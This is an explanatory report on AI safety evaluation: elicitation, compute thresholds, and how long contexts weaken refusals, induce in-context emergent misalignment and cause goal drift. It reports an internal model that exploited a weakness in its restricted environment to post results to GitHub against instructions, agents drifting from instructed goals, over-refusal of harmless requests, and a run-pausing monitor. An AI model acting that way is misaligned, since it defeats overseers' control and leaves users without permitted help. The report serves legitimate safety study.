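A model that scores well on a sound test has the ability being tested, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right approach. Evaluators call this search elicitation. They cannot try every prompt and harness, so they have to judge how much more a determined user could achieve. For a dangerous ability, that user may have a large collection of specialised documents and months to work on one task.

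METR tries several harnesses, runs each task six times and checks whether the model had enough tokens. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and using the best result when measuring a system's maximum capability.

Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In its later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI said about elicitation and the tools available to the model. It also extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead on aggressive assumptions, but could not rule out a sudden break.

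Developers' safety frameworks call for similar efforts. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's framework also calls for testing with suitable harnesses. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy directed evaluators to consider the harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. It also required a new full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, which can catch gains after release that a single test before release would miss.

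### What compute thresholds leave out

Some laws use the amount of computation in training to estimate how capable a model is likely to be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and places additional duties on its developer. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold.

Prompting does not count towards this total, and would add little if it did. Processing a million tokens with a model of GPT-3's size takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so reaching the threshold would take 3.7 million such prompts. The effect on capability can be disproportionately large. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others in which some improvements made after training, including better harnesses, increased capability as much as using 10 to 100 times more computation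 in pretraining would. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ while staying well below the threshold.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute can still be useful for deciding which models to examine first, because models above it usually benefit from better prompts and harnesses too. But as these methods improve, they will change what a model just below the threshold can do, and its training compute will not reflect that. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include how well the model adapts to new tasks and which tools it has access to. Both depend on what happens in the context window.

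## Safety behaviour in long contexts

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and follow rules, and most tests of this behaviour have used short prompts. But an agent may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context window. If a longer prompt can make a released model more capable, it may also change how safely the model behaves. The prompt's length could weaken the effect of training or of earlier instructions. The prompt could also contain examples of bad behaviour that the model then imitates.

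### Harmful requests with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (December 2025) examined the effect of length in *When Refusals Fail* by adding irrelevant text to harmful requests. They used the 44 public test tasks of AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers areas such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The agents use simulated tools, so they cannot do real damage. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, which names the first tool to use and gives step-by-step instructions. This made it more likely that any failure was due to the padding, not the difficulty of the task.

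They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. A scoring program measured how much of each task the agent completed, and a language model judged whether the agent had refused. The table shows how the results changed as random padding, placed after the task, grew to the longest length tested.

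| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell to zero | fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell by 10 points | fell slightly, then rose near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens | stayed very high |

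Hadeliya and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, which have context windows of one and two million tokens, lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast clearly did, since its scores collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, but in the detailed results GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks halved at 200,000. There are two figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusals because they fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section.

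The kind of padding and its position also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to where the agent had to act. A real agent's context contains code, tool results and its own earlier steps, so its behaviour could change at quite different context lengths.

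### Why ability and refusals need separate measures

An agent completes a harmful task only if it does not refuse and is able to do the work. If r is the refusal rate and c is the average score on tasks it does not refuse, then roughly

score on harmful tasks = (1 − r) × c

GPT-4.1-nano's results show how the two combine. The table uses its score on harmless tasks as an estimate of c.

| | Refusal rate | Ability (c) | Estimated score on harmful tasks |
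|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 5% | 80% | 76% |
| 200,000 tokens of padding | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| If only refusals had changed | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| If only ability had changed | 5% | 40% | 38% |

The estimate falls to about a third of its original value, which matches the threefold drop Hadeliya and colleagues measured. Lost ability accounts for more of the drop than added refusals do. The calculation is rough because harmful and harmless tasks may differ in difficulty and an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses.

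Grok 4 Fast shows the greater risk of relying on a single score. A model that can no longer complete any task does no harm in the test, however rarely it refuses. If a later model still completed 80% of the tasks it attempted on long prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 80% to 40%, the share of harmful tasks it completed would rise from 16% to 48%. Evaluators who had recorded only how many harmful tasks Grok 4 Fast completed would have had no warning of this.

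Refusal rates can also be misleading. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals, and Grok 4 Fast refused even some harmless tasks. An agent that refuses after several tool calls may also have already done part of the harm. These late refusals were rare, but they made up a larger share of refusals in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

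### Narrow examples with broad effects

The content of a prompt can change a model's behaviour more directly than padding does. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of harmful demonstrations follows the same power law as that of harmless ones and tends to be stronger in larger models. Instruction tuning may not prevent this, since Arora and colleagues saw unsafe behaviour return after enough demonstrations.

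Examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also lead a model to give harmful or reckless answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* reported that examples in the prompt can cause it too.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 other questions. Across ten sets of examples on each subject, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. The rates were almost as high on 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, the model advised cutting off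 all contact with friends and family at home. A language model graded the answers, and human raters who checked a sample mostly agreed with its grades.

When the prompt presented the same advice as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The rate rose again if the prompt included an instruction to continue in the manner of the documents, but stayed at zero if the documents contained sound advice. The bad advice therefore led to misaligned answers only when the model treated it as behaviour to imitate.

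Using more than four examples did not clearly make the problem worse. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding incoherent answers.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

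Two examples of financial advice were enough to get the model to comply, much as a few demonstrations are enough for a model to recognise a familiar task. With more examples, the model refused more often, perhaps because the pattern became easier to recognise as harmful. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the increase in refusals could also come from the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

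Susceptibility varied widely between models. With eight examples of financial advice, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.6% of Kimi K2.5's. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with only 32 answers from each model per condition, the test could have missed a true rate of up to about 9%. Open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent effect, in some cases even with 128 examples. These results give no sign that larger models are more susceptible.

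For agents, the apparent source of the bad advice also matters. One test prompted models to continue an earlier pattern of reckless financial advice. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but only 1.0% when it appeared as the output of a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued the pattern in both cases. In all four tests, each with 105 answers, a developer message labelling the material as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around that message.

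### Goal drift over long runs

An agent's own history can work like a set of demonstrations. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies they invested in. During the simulation, the agents received emails and news reports that contained arguments for higher profits but no instructions to change the goal.

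All four models drifted to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but only when its instructions firmly ruled out other aims. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, it and GPT-4o abandoned that goal almost completely under pressure to cut emissions. Two smaller models drifted only about half as far. The more capable models therefore did not reliably drift less, and the wording of the instructions affected them more.

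To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues then had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. Most models drifted more after a longer first phase. Replacing that phase with meaningless text of the same length removed most of the drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's earlier responses with noise, drift increased with the number of such responses. The agents seemed to continue whatever pattern was in their history. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

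Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

where A is the money in investments that fit the goal, B is the money in those that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. If the agent invests everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong investments.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed close to zero drift from their goal over 30 steps under pressure. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning drifted further, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered within ten steps. Many of the others bought the right investments with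 new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A model that is steady in its own runs may therefore be less steady when it continues another agent's work.

The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated hospital emergency department, where the agent only had to put patients in order, most models recovered after taking over. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler decisions made recovery easier. They ran each test only five or ten times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

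The hospital test also shows that drift is not always harmful, because the instructions told the agent to put insured patients first while the pressure was to put the sickest first. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents were more likely to break rules that conflicted with security or privacy than rules that protected them. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. An agent that never drifts is only as safe as its instructions, but if an agent drifts towards security, someone could manipulate it by inventing a security concern.

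### Safety guidance in the prompt

The ability to learn from a prompt also lets a model use detailed safety rules that its weights do not contain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Qwen3 models in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They compared a one-sentence safety reminder with a tool for looking up relevant rules in a 107-rule document. The table shows the average percentages of harmful requests that received safe responses and of harmless requests that the model refused.

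| Set-up | 4B model: safe responses | 4B: harmless requests refused | 14B model: safe responses | 14B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 65.7 | 6.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Short reminder | 77.9 | 12.5 | 88.7 | 14.4 |
| Rules to look up | 92.8 | 23.4 | 97.7 | 28.4 |
| Rules to look up, after further training | 98.9 | 6.0 | 98.6 | 5.8 |

With access to the rules, the smaller model gave 79% fewer unsafe responses and the larger one 91% fewer. But both models refused many more harmless requests, because they applied rules that did not fit. Further training in when to consult the rules and how to apply them seemed to solve this problem.

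The averages overstate how complete the solution is. The drop in unnecessary refusals came mostly from one benchmark, OR-Bench, and the harmless training requests came from the same collection. On the other four benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model still refused more harmless requests after training than it had with no guidance. The model that graded the safety tests also supplied rewards during training, which may have raised the final safety scores. The test requests were short, so the results do not show whether a model would still apply the rules after 200,000 tokens of other work.

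### Long conversations

Developers have reported similar problems in their own products. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may direct a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal thoughts but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

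Four months later, Anthropic published results for its models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses. In the last column, the models had to continue real conversations, some of which an older model had handled badly.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Continued conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
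| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The three models did almost equally well on single messages but differed widely on the longer tests, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have missed the differences. Each column uses different cases, so the drop from one column to the next does not measure the effect of length alone.

A model can be good at correcting one kind of behaviour and bad at another. Anthropic ran a similar test with older conversations in which a model may have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%. Anthropic attributes the difference to having trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more.

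Earlier messages can also make a model safer. A question that looks ordinary by itself may be alarming after a user has shown signs of distress. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), training ChatGPT to notice such signs improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT can also carry short notes about serious warning signs into later conversations for a limited time.

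### Agents that run for hours or days

A long agent run can be riskier than a short one even if the model's behaviour does not get worse with length, because the agent has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the probability of an unwanted action is p at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, this is 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000.

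OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by an internal model designed to work for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at this point. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught such behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

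OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. When it trained the model specifically to retain them, the model stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the decline comes from a lack of suitable training and that developers can reduce it. OpenAI did not publish figures.

The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it. The company tested the monitor by recreating a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity. Outside researchers rarely have such records of real work. The padding and goal-drift studies used models released in 2025 or earlier and artificial histories, mostly of no more than 200,000 tokens. The leading models of late 2026 accept about five times as much text.
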